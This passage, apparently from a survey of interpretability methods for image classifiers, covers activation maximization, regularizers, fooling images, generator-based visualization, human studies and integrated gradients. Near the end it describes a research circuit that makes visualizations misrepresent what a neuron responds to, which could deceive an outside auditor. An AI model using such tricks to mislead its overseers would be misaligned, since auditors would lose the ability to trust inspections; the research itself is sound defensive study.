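The researchers noticed all of this while using the tool, and they did not report how many channels detect something recognizable or how much each layer fluctuates. Zeiler and Fergus had found nearly the opposite when they shifted photographs, with conv1 changing far more than fc7. The two findings may be compatible, because Zeiler and Fergus moved photographs of labelled objects, whereas the camera mostly filmed things outside the 1,000 classes. Yosinski and colleagues also singled out steady channels in conv5, which is weak evidence about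 the layer as a whole. A fair test would be to film a motionless scene and compare how much each layer's activation vector changes between frames, relative to the vector's length.

The word "detector" needs the same caution. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined an fc6 unit in AlexNet whose 60 most activating photographs included 59 Monarch butterflies. The network had correctly labelled 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, so the other 1,182 activated the unit less strongly, including 72 that didn't activate it at all. They concluded that none of the units they examined in AlexNet's last hidden layers should be called an object detector. Their test can't settle whether conv5_151 is a face detector, because it scores units against ImageNet's classes, which don't include faces.

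### Why the search produces noise

Without regularizers, activation maximization on a large network tends to produce images with extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns, and copies of small motifs with no overall arrangement. The extreme values arise because these networks behave almost linearly over a wide range of inputs. Doubling a pixel's value roughly doubles what it adds to the activation, so the search can keep raising the activation by making pixel values more extreme.

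Yosinski and colleagues offer an explanation for the fine patterns based on the first layer, whose edge filters range from coarse to fine. Photographs contain much more coarse structure than fine. The five coarsest edge filters had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest.

Suppose a conv2 unit uses both kinds of information equally. With a weight of 1 on a coarse filter and 17 on a fine one, their average contributions are 90 and about 92. But the gradient depends only on the weights, so raising the fine filter's activation by 1 increases the unit's sum 17 times as much as raising the coarse filter's by 1. A search that follows the gradient will therefore add mostly fine patterns.

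The group calls this hypothesis tentative. It requires conv2's weights on fine filters to be larger, but the paper reports only the activations.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point to another cause, the way layers shrink their grids. AlexNet's first layer moves an 11-pixel-wide filter four pixels at a time, so along a row, three of every four pixels fall under three filter positions and the fourth falls under only two. Backpropagation adds up the contributions from all the positions, which can leave a pattern in the gradient that repeats every four pixels, whatever the unit responds to. Pooling has a similar effect. Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand the noise either, and both causes could contribute.

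### Four regularizers

Mahendran and Vedaldi had added penalties to the quantity they were optimizing. Yosinski and colleagues instead alter the image directly after each step:

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

Here a is the chosen unit's activation, η is the step size, and r is an operation that makes the image slightly more regular. This form is more general than a penalty because r can be an operation that doesn't correspond to the gradient of any penalty, such as setting some pixels to zero. Pixel values are measured relative to the average training image, so setting a pixel to zero gives it the average value rather than making it black.

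They tried four versions of r, three of which they describe as new.

**L2 decay** multiplies every pixel by 1 − θ, where θ is a small number. This prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the image, since large values shrink the most. Simonyan and colleagues had used it before. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, it amounts to assuming that pixel values follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. This prior does not depend on how the pixels are arranged, so the rows (4, 4, −4, −4) and (4, −4, 4, −4) are equally probable. Decay therefore does not specifically suppress fine patterns.

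**Gaussian blur** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which removes fine patterns. A single blur with a width (standard deviation) of one pixel removes more than 98% of a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, but only about 5% of stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. Blurring is slow, so the group blurred only every few steps. Blurring less often loses little because repeated blurs add up, so that four blurs of width 1 have the same effect as one of width 2. The total variation penalty works in a similar way.

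**Clipping pixels of small norm** removes faint background patterns. Even when part of the image already shows what the unit responds to, the gradient is rarely exactly zero elsewhere, so the search fills the background with patterns that slightly increase the activation. Clipping measures each pixel's norm, the combined size of its three colour values, and sets the pixels with the smallest norms to zero.

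**Clipping pixels of small contribution** also removes clutter, but according to what each pixel does for the unit. The exact way to find a pixel's contribution is to set it to zero and see how much the activation changes. For an image 227 pixels wide, that means running the network 51,529 times at every step. The group used an approximation that needs only one gradient:

contribution of a pixel ≈ | Σ x · ∂a/∂x |, summed over its three colour values

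This is a small input-level attribution step within the search. Taking the absolute value ensures that the step removes only pixels with little effect on the activation and keeps those that strongly lower it.

The table shows one step of the search on a row of five grey pixels, with a step size of 10, and then the effect of applying each regularizer separately to the result. Decay reduces each pixel's value by 10%. The blur weights each pixel by ½ and each of its two neighbours by ¼, repeating the end pixels at the edges. Each kind of clipping sets two of the five pixels to zero. For simplicity, the gradient stays the same after the step.

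| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | 90 | 6 | −10 | 1 | 20 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After the step | 100 | 8 | −20 | 2 | 20 |
| L2 decay | 90 | 7.2 | −18 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Blur | 77 | 24 | −7.5 | 1 | 15.5 |
| Small-norm clipping | 100 | 0 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Small-contribution clipping | 100 | 8 | −20 | 0 | 0 |

The two kinds of clipping give different results for pixels 2 and 5. Pixel 5 is fairly bright but has no effect on the unit, so clipping by contribution removes it and clipping by norm keeps it. Pixel 2 is faint but contributes 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, more than pixels 4 and 5 do.

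### Settings chosen by eye

Each regularizer made the images somewhat clearer on its own, but too much of it did harm. Strong decay made the search fail, and strong clipping made the images harder to interpret. To find combinations that worked, the group tried 300 random settings, looked at the results and kept four:

| Decay per step | Blur | Pixels clipped by norm | Pixels clipped by contribution |
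|---|---|---|---|
| none | width 0.5, every 4 steps | 50% | none |
| 30% | none | 20% | none |
| 0.01% | width 1.0, every 4 steps | none | none |
| none | width 0.5, every 4 steps | none | 90% |

For the "gorilla" unit, the settings in the first row produced a sparse set of important regions, those in the second row produced fine patterns, and those in the third row produced coarse patterns. The group thought the third row was best overall and used it for most of their published images, but they recommended looking at all four styles together.

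Yosinski and colleagues present the regularizers as most effective in combination, but none of these settings uses more than two. The preferred setting uses no clipping, and its decay is weak enough that a pixel would keep about 90% of its value after 1,000 steps, so the blur must provide nearly all of the regularization.

The images are open to objection as evidence of what the units had learned, because the researchers chose settings that gave recognizable images and selected by hand which ones to print. If a unit responds equally to dog faces and to a texture that has no name, settings chosen this way are likely to favour the dog faces.

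Yosinski and colleagues write that the regularizers are meant to bias the search towards images that people can interpret. They state in their captions that they chose the settings after reviewing images and picked the examples by hand. They also published an image for every channel of all five convolutional layers, made with one fixed setting, so readers can look beyond the selected examples. They give no count to support their claim that one can guess the class from its images "in nearly every case", and tests with human subjects came only later.

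The group's best argument is that the coherent shapes in the images must come from the network's weights. Some of the synthetic beetles have a coherent shape more than 100 pixels across, and blurring and clipping contain no information about beetles. The group took this as evidence against the common view that classifiers learn only what distinguishes the classes, such as a jaguar's spots, and ignore the fact that a jaguar has four legs. Earlier searches may have produced unrealistic images only because their priors were too weak.

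This argument seems right but incomplete. Choosing among 300 settings can't produce a beetle from a network that has learned nothing about beetles, but it can hide other inputs that activate the unit just as strongly. The paper also doesn't report how strongly the finished images activate their units, so readers can't tell how much activation was lost to make the images clearer.

Many images made with such regularizers are also less coherent than the beetles. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of a whole one. A search that changes pixels separately can easily raise the activation by adding another shiny green patch, so they don't conclude that the network has learned only the pieces.

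The group also ran the search from four random starts for each channel. The resulting images varied more in higher layers, with a large increase between conv5 and fc6. The group interpreted this as growing invariance. Dosovitskiy and Brox found the largest loss of recoverable detail between the same two layers in AlexNet.

### From blurring to *Feature Visualization*

The best-known successor to these images is a 2017 article in which Olah and colleagues studied GoogLeNet, a deeper ImageNet network. The connection is loose. Olah and colleagues don't cite the toolbox paper, and they credit blurring to an earlier paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune. Olah and his coauthor Mordvintsev had also started from their own pictures in *Inceptionism*. But both groups had to restrict the search for images, because an unrestricted search ends in noise. Olah and colleagues order the methods by how strongly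 they restrict the search, up to simply looking through existing photographs. They place blurring near the weak end and object that it suppresses real edges along with the noise.

They relied mainly on two other techniques. First, they extended jitter, the small random shifts from *Inceptionism*, with slight random rescaling and rotation, so that only patterns that still activated the unit after these changes would remain. Second, they represented the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and adjusted the strength of each wave instead of the pixels, on a scale that made coarse waves easier to change.

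Suppose one unit on the dial for a coarse wave changes the image 10 times as much as one unit on the dial for a fine wave. If the network's response is equally sensitive to both waves, the gradient for the coarse dial is 10 times as large, so each step of the search turns that dial 10 times as far. Each unit also has 10 times the effect, so the coarse wave changes 100 times as much as the fine one. This scaling doesn't change which images are possible or which score best, but it probably changes which ones the search reaches. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the scaling only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer.

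They were also more concerned that one image can mislead. The image for one channel showed the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When they searched for several images at once and added a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. The photographs that activated the channel included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another channel responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, a stranger mixture than the dogs and flowers of conv5_2. The reward for variety can also introduce things, such as eyes, that have nothing to do with the channel.

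Olah and colleagues published images for every channel of GoogLeNet, along with Lucid, the code that makes them. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced their article, describes a progression from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects. A few months later, Google Research conceded in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that this work had not shown how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

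The follow-up introduced "semantic dictionaries", an answer that resembles the 2015 toolbox. According to a passage quoted in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), they pair each neuron's activation with an image for that neuron and sort the pairs by activation strength. A reader can see which channels respond most to a given photograph, and what each seems to detect, without remembering channel numbers.

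Other tools for browsing units add measurements. The project page for Bau and colleagues' Network Dissection lists channels with their best-matching concepts and overlap scores. One channel for trains has a score of 0.293, about seven times the threshold for counting as a detector. Websites such as Neuronpedia have since extended this kind of browsing to language models. Their entries are mostly features learned by sparse autoencoders, shown with the text passages that activate them most.

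## Generated images as a view of a neuron: Nguyen and colleagues, 2016

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, three members of the toolbox group, had shown in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) that a network's confidence reveals little about what an image looks like. They made "fooling images" that CaffeNet labelled with over 99% confidence, although people saw only static or abstract patterns. In 2016 the same three researchers published two methods, one of them with Dosovitskiy and Brox, that keep activation maximization closer to recognizable images. The new pictures looked far more realistic, but it was less clear how much of the realism came from the neuron.

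### Fooling images

Nguyen and his colleagues made most of the fooling images with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. The algorithm stores the best image found so far for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. At each step, it copies one of these images, alters the copy at random and runs it through the network. If the network gives the copy a higher probability for some class than it gave that class's stored image, the copy replaces the stored image.

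The group represented the images in two ways. In the first, every pixel changes independently, so the images look something like television static. In the second, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, so a single change to the network affects the whole image, and symmetrical or repeating patterns arise easily. People had already bred recognizable pictures with such networks by selecting the ones they liked, and the group hoped the algorithm would produce recognizable images too.

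When images were evolved with independent pixels, the network's median confidence across the classes was only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, though it reached at least 99% for 45 classes. With patterned images, the median was 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. Following the gradient of a class's probability also produced mostly unrecognizable images, which the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

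Once you know an image's label, you can often see why the network assigned it. The "starfish" image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" image has red stitching on white. Many images repeat one motif, and removing some copies slightly lowered the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that networks learn local features rather than the overall structure of objects, a view that the toolbox paper soon disputed.

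Softmax helps explain the extreme confidence. If one class scores 16 and the other 999 score 0, the first gets a probability of 99.99%, whatever the image looks like. The group's own explanation is that a classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, but not how probable the image is. The region of possible images it assigns to a class can therefore be far larger than the region that photographs of that class occupy. Erhan and colleagues' method has the same weakness.

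Different networks gave some of the images the same label. Two ImageNet networks with the same layout but different random starting weights gave the same top label to about 64% of them. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different layouts, the figure was about 20%.

The group also retrained networks with an extra class for fooling images. This did not protect a small digit network, even after 15 rounds. For an ImageNet network, the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But that network may mainly have learned to recognize the drawing style, since it also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made with the same encoding into the fooling class.

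### Several pictures for one neuron

A "bell pepper" neuron has to respond to red and green peppers, whole and cut, alone and in piles. A search that starts from noise has no reason to settle on one of these, so one corner of the image may turn into part of a red pepper and another into part of a green one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, suspected that this was why the pictures were often incoherent. They call each kind of image that excites a neuron a facet, and they run a separate search for each one:

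1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of bell peppers and compute the fc7 code of each.
2. Reduce each code from 4,096 numbers to 50, and then to a point on a two-dimensional map where photographs with similar codes lie close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. In each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
5. Run activation maximization from each of the ten averages, using total variation and jitter as regularizers.

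One search produced a single red pepper on a white background. Others produced several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant, on a cutting board or against a dark background. The facets of the "grocery store" neuron differed even more, with rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. The network sometimes assigned a higher probability to figs or custard apples than to "grocery store" for these pictures, which is reasonable because many of the training photographs for the class show little except produce.

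The starting image doesn't fully determine the result. When the group started from a photograph of a stuffed pepper, the search seemed to remove the stuffing and produce a whole pepper. The neuron may ignore stuffing, or whole peppers may be so common in the training photographs that the search ends up producing one from almost any starting image. Sorting the photographs into clusters shows only what the class contains, so it would not have raised this question.

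For hidden units, the group clustered the 1,000 validation images that activated each unit most. They saw no distinct facets in conv1 and conv2, but from conv3 upwards the facets differed more and more. The image generated for one fc6 unit looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that activated this unit most also included whales and sharks, so it may detect "something underwater", or the clustering may have failed to separate its facets. For another unit, searches that started from a photocopier and from a truck both produced an image of a yellow dog.

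Nguyen and colleagues set the number of pictures to ten, so it doesn't measure how many things a neuron detects. The clustering step would return ten clusters even if all the photographs were nearly identical. They leave open how to find the true number. The averages used as starting images also bring in the colour layout of real photographs, so a natural blue sky in the finished picture may come from the starting image.

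### Searching a generator's code

The second method goes further and changes what the search can draw. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, placed a trained image generator G in front of the network under study. The generator turns a code y into an image G(y), and the search adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

ŷ = argmax ( a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ), over all codes y

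Here a is the activation of the chosen neuron, and λ is 0.005, so the penalty on large codes is weak. The generator's weights stay fixed, and the final image is G(ŷ).

The generator came from work that Dosovitskiy and Brox published in 2016. Their 2015 decoders, trained on squared error alone, had given blurred averages. The 2016 generator also learned to rebuild photographs from CaffeNet's codes, but its training had three goals:

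- The reconstruction should be close to the photograph, pixel by pixel.
- It should produce similar features in a fixed comparison network, which was CaffeNet up to its last pooling layer.
- A second network, trained at the same time to tell reconstructions from photographs, should fail to do so.

The third goal discourages blur, because a blurred average is easy to tell from a photograph.

Nguyen and colleagues mostly used the generator for fc6. They kept each entry of the code between zero and three times its standard deviation on ImageNet's validation photographs. Zero is the lowest value possible after ReLU, and the upper limit stops the search from using codes far outside the range that photographs produce. They found that these limits substantially improved the images.

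Generators for the convolutional layers reconstruct photographs more accurately, but they produced worse images when used to visualize neurons, full of repeated fragments. This is probably because nothing coordinates the different parts of the image during the search. Each entry of a convolutional code affects only a small area, whereas an fc6 entry can affect the whole image.

The chain rule shows how the generator restricts the search:

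∂a/∂y = (∂G/∂y)ᵀ · ∂a/∂x

The pixel gradient ∂a/∂x passes back through the generator to its code, so the search can only change the image in ways the generator allows. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 times the first of two pixels minus 3 times the second. A search over pixels brightens the first and darkens the second, which produces an edge. Now suppose the generator's code is a single number, and the generator sets both pixels to it. The gradient for the code is 5 − 3 = 2, so the search brightens both pixels. The result is a uniform bright patch, which is the best image this generator can produce but doesn't show that the neuron responds to an edge.

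### Where the realism comes from

A real generator can draw far more than plain patches, but the same objection applies. It learned to imitate ImageNet photographs, so almost anything it draws will look somewhat natural. If a picture for the "table lamp" neuron shows one lamp, upright and in the middle, that arrangement may come from the neuron or from the generator. The default setup was also rather circular, because the group used CaffeNet to help train the generator and then used the generator to depict CaffeNet's neurons.

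The researchers recognized the problem and ran several controls. The most direct one used networks trained on 2,000 classes, of which 1,000 contained ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 contained altered ones. They trained three such networks, each with a different alteration:

- cutting each photograph into quarters and rejoining them in random order
- swapping the colour channels
- blurring the photograph

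The same generator produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details for the neurons trained on altered photographs, while its pictures for the ordinary classes often looked natural. A neuron's preferred features can therefore override the generator's tendency to produce natural-looking images.

The picture for the school bus neuron didn't show a bus in a standard view, and only about 2% of the training photographs of school buses do. In a second control, on composition, the group moved those photographs into a class of their own and trained a new network. The picture for the new class's neuron showed a whole bus with wheels and windows.

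They also used the generator on networks that had played no part in its training:

| Network under study | Trained to recognize | Quality of the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 205 kinds of place | good |
| Heavily modified CaffeNet | 101 human activities in video | decent but less sharp |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet classes | worse than for CaffeNet |
| ResNet, 50 layers | ImageNet classes | worse than for GoogLeNet |

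The pictures generated for hidden units in the place network broadly matched the labels that workers had given the same units in Zhou and colleagues' study. The group also compared the pictures with their nearest neighbours among the training photographs and found no sign of copying.

These controls rule out the strongest version of the objection, that the generator would draw the same kind of scene whatever the neuron preferred, but the generator could still fill in details that don't affect the neuron's activation. The neurons for the altered classes were all trained on consistently altered photographs, so training would tend to make them prefer such images. A more demanding test would train a class on photographs with random colours. If the image generated for that class still had natural colours, they would have to come from the generator.

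The transfer results also limit what we can learn from the pictures about differences between networks. ResNet's pictures were the poorest, even though ResNet was more accurate than CaffeNet. The group suspected that the cause was ResNet's mismatch with the generator or its depth. The generator also drew human and animal faces badly, so a poor picture of a face neuron is weak evidence about the neuron. As with the toolbox's regularizers, the researchers chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how recognizable a picture was and how strongly it activated its neuron.

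### Testing the pictures on people

Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2016 that "there is no way to rigorously measure human-interpretability". Later researchers measured part of it by testing whether images used to explain a neuron help people predict how it will respond. The three studies below used Olah and colleagues' 2017 method or an adaptation of it, so they test generated images in general rather than the deep generator's specifically.

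Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed ten people two photographs and asked which one strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet. As a guide, participants saw nine images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it least. These were either generated images or photographs. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images, 92% with photographs, and close to the 50% expected by chance without any guide.

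The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline. People were also more confident with photographs, and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap in the same condition was wider, with 72% accuracy for generated images and 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Accuracy was only slightly higher for channels hand-picked for their clear pictures than for random ones, and the difference was not significant.

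Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as a guide to other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how a network handles natural images. Their reply is convincing for this task. But the main claim made for generated images is that they isolate the cause of a response when photographs can't, for example by showing that a neuron responds to a dog's eyes rather than its whole face, and the task doesn't test that claim.

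Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different part. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. The study had 323 online participants, with 50 in each condition of the main experiment. Two of the researchers also took the test.

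Accuracy was 67% with generated images (the abstract gives 68%), between 66% and 67% with other guides, including photographs, and 60% with no guide. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would have scored 63%. If people either know the answer or guess, 60% accuracy means they knew it in 20% of trials, and 67% means 34%. Generated images therefore helped a little, but did not isolate causes better than photographs did. The patch had a fixed size and shape, so the test may have missed finer understanding, such as telling an eye from the fur around it.

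The largest study, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), used the first task again with 767 units from nine networks and over 1,900 participants. Participants were about 80% accurate with photographs. Generated images helped them less for every network the researchers made such images for. These images worked significantly better for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary version, but still not as well as photographs.

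| Study | Participants | Task | Generated images | Photographs | No guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | choose between two photographs | 82% | 92% | near chance |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | 323 | choose between two covered copies | 67% | about 66–67% | 60% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | over 1,900 | choose between two photographs | lower than photographs | about 80% | not reported |

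Chance is 50% in every row.

In the 2023 study, the researchers also made the task slightly harder for two networks by replacing the photographs with the highest and lowest activations in ImageNet with slightly less extreme ones. Accuracy dropped sharply when people had photographs as a guide, and fell nearly to chance when they had generated images. So generated images help people recognize a unit's most extreme photographs, but hardly help with slightly less extreme ones.

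Even the easy task may overstate how well people understand a unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* gives an example in which the images that activate a unit least include corn. If one of the two test photographs also shows corn, a participant can rule it out without knowing what the unit detects. The paper describes a control that replaces the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, so anyone who scores above 50% must be relying on something else. But elimination can't explain all of the earlier results. When Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was still 64% with a generated image and 73% with a photograph.

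### Pictures that don't match the neuron's behaviour

The experiments with people measure how useful the pictures are on average. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether a picture has to match a neuron's behaviour at all. They built a circuit that makes the picture for a neuron show one thing while the neuron responds to another.

Suppose neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to donuts. The researchers add a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image. This is an easy distinction, because a search starts from noise and never looks like a photograph. The circuit can be written with a large constant k:

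B = ReLU(D − kE)
C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

With k = 100, the new neuron A behaves as follows:

| Input | E | D | F | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated feather | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated donut | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Unit A responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximization produces a picture of a donut for it. The researchers replaced every last-layer unit of GoogLeNet with a circuit that behaves this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Using a different method, they made activation maximization produce nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, without any loss of accuracy. A company could in principle use this to deceive an outside auditor, though the researchers present it mainly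 as a proof of concept.

They then looked for a similar mismatch in an ordinary GoogLeNet. For each class, they compared the activations from the generated picture with those from photographs of the class, layer by layer. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and photographs of different classes score 0. The generated pictures scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, so a generated cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of pizza. The similarity increased only in the last third.

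The test by Geirhos and colleagues shows that generated pictures activate the class neuron by a largely different route than natural images do, so they are poor evidence about the steps in between. Geirhos and colleagues also conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. This seems too strong as a general claim, because a picture can take an unusual route and still correctly show what the neuron detects. The test also covered only last-layer neurons, whose classes are known in advance.

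Their third argument is mathematical. A perfect activation maximizer finds where a function is highest, and running it in reverse finds where the function is lowest, but neither reveals much about the values in between. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions x and x¹⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so someone who knew only the extremes couldn't tell them apart. But at x = 0.8, the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.11.

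The researchers prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting activations from the two extremes can guarantee a better prediction than always guessing the midpoint. This holds even if the function is assumed to be convex. The proof covers the worst case, and trained neurons may be much more predictable. People did predict activations well above chance in the easy tasks. Still, the result fits the 2023 experiment, in which generated images stopped helping once the photographs were less extreme. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other methods, such as looking at real images.

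### Newer methods and tests

Newer methods try to make the pictures more informative, and some of their developers have tested them on people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of one method, MACO, with 174 participants and the 2021 task with covered photographs. How often people picked the right copy differed significantly between methods. However, the units came from the output layer, and these should be easier to interpret than hidden units because each stands for a single class.

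*VITAL* (2025) proposes a method that brings generated images closer to the distribution of real ones. In its study, 58 participants rated how well images matched a given word or a set of photographs, and also described images in their own words. On the description task, the method's median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher than those of other methods. This shows that the new images are easier to name, but not that they help people predict a neuron's behaviour, because a method could score higher by making images look more natural without revealing anything more about the neuron.

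Other researchers have returned to the 2016 idea with more powerful generators. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-made regularizers may introduce biases, and describes two recent methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, that search for a prompt to a diffusion model instead of adjusting pixels. It reports that such methods can fail on units inside a network, and proposes an alternative called EnergyDPS. Because a diffusion model can make almost any prompt look like a photograph, a realistic image is even weaker evidence about a neuron than it was in 2016. Networks trained on cut-up or recoloured photographs would also be a good test of these methods.

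## How explaining one prediction differs: Sundararajan and colleagues, 2016

Even an accurate description of what a neuron detects doesn't explain why a network gave a particular photograph its label. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan and colleagues tried to work out how much each pixel had contributed to a single prediction.

Sundararajan and colleagues distinguish explaining one prediction from the aims of earlier work. They put the work of Erhan and colleagues and of Le in one group, which interprets specific neurons. They put Mahendran and Vedaldi, Dosovitskiy and Brox, and Yosinski and colleagues in another, which interprets the representations that neurons capture during a prediction. The division is rough, since much of Yosinski and colleagues' paper is about single channels. Sundararajan and colleagues list Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet among the existing ways of measuring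 how much each input feature matters.

### One gradient, two pictures

Simonyan and colleagues had used the same gradient for both aims in 2013. Write S(x) for a class's score, before softmax, on image x. To picture the class in general, they used activation maximization, following the gradient for many steps from the average training image to maximize

S(x) − λ‖x‖²

To explain the score of one photograph, they computed ∂S/∂x once, at that photograph, and left the image unchanged. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute value among the three colour channels and displayed these values as a saliency map. The map is bright where a small change to a pixel would change the score most.

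If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the saliency map and the image that maximizes the score would both show the weights, much as a picture of a first-layer filter does, though the saliency map would leave out their signs. In a deep network, the saliency map for one photograph of a dog may not resemble the map for another, or the image that maximizes the "dog" score.

Simonyan and colleagues also used saliency maps to locate objects. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in a map as a sample of the object's colours and the darkest 30% as a sample of the background's. They then used these colours to separate the object from the background, because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. Although their network had learned only from image labels, the method had an error rate of 46.4% in ImageNet's 2013 localization challenge, compared with 29.9% for the winner.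 The maps therefore contain information about where objects are, but this doesn't show that they pick out the pixels the network relied on.

### Saturation

A gradient describes only small changes, so it can miss a pixel that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

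The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call this flattening saturation.

In 2016 the group had found the same problem in GoogLeNet. The network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994, but most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of or above the camera. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997. The gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes when the probability is already close to 1, but it doesn't show what made the probability so high.

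To find out how common saturation is, Sundararajan and colleagues took 30 random ImageNet photographs and made darkened copies, which they call counterfactuals, by multiplying all the pixel values by a number α between 0 and 1. For every photograph, the probability of the top label flattened as α increased, usually by about α = 0.2. Softmax can't be the whole explanation, because the scores before softmax and the activations of intermediate layers flattened too. In the deepest of these layers, the pattern of activations hardly changed once α was above 0.6.

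### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues therefore computed gradients, which they call interior gradients, at every darkened copy as well as at the original. For the camera photograph, the gradients at low α were largest on the camera, and the area above it gained importance only at higher α. Since most of the probability had built up at low α, they considered the gradients there better evidence of what drove the prediction.

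Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that the network first recognizes distinctive patterns and then refines its prediction using weaker ones. But the network processes each darkened copy separately, so the order in which patterns matter along the path may not match the order of any steps in processing the original photograph.

Integrated gradients combine these gradients into one number for each pixel. Let F be the network's output, x the image, and x′ a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. For photographs, the group used a black image. The attribution to pixel i (strictly, to one of its colour values) is

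IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the pixel's average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image. The formula multiplies this average by the pixel's value in the image minus its value in the baseline. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2, so the average is ½. The input changes by 2, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1.

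The attributions always add up to the change in the output:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This property, called completeness, holds because each small step along the line changes F by the sum of every pixel's gradient times its change, and these changes in F add up to the total change. In GoogLeNet, the probability of the label is close to zero for a black image, so the attributions divide up nearly all of the photograph's score. In practice, adding up the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line usually gives the total to within 5%.

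The result depends on the baseline. A pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however the network uses it, so with a black baseline, the black pixels of a black cat get zero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A black image or an image of random noise would qualify, but they note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

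Sundararajan and colleagues justify the formula with axioms because they found that no experiment could reliably distinguish a bad attribution method from a strangely behaving network. One axiom requires a feature to have a non-zero attribution if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. The plain gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all violate this axiom. Another axiom requires two networks that compute the same function to have the same attributions.

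The axioms still leave a choice of method. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. A method from economics switches the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, which gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

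### Evidence from GoogLeNet

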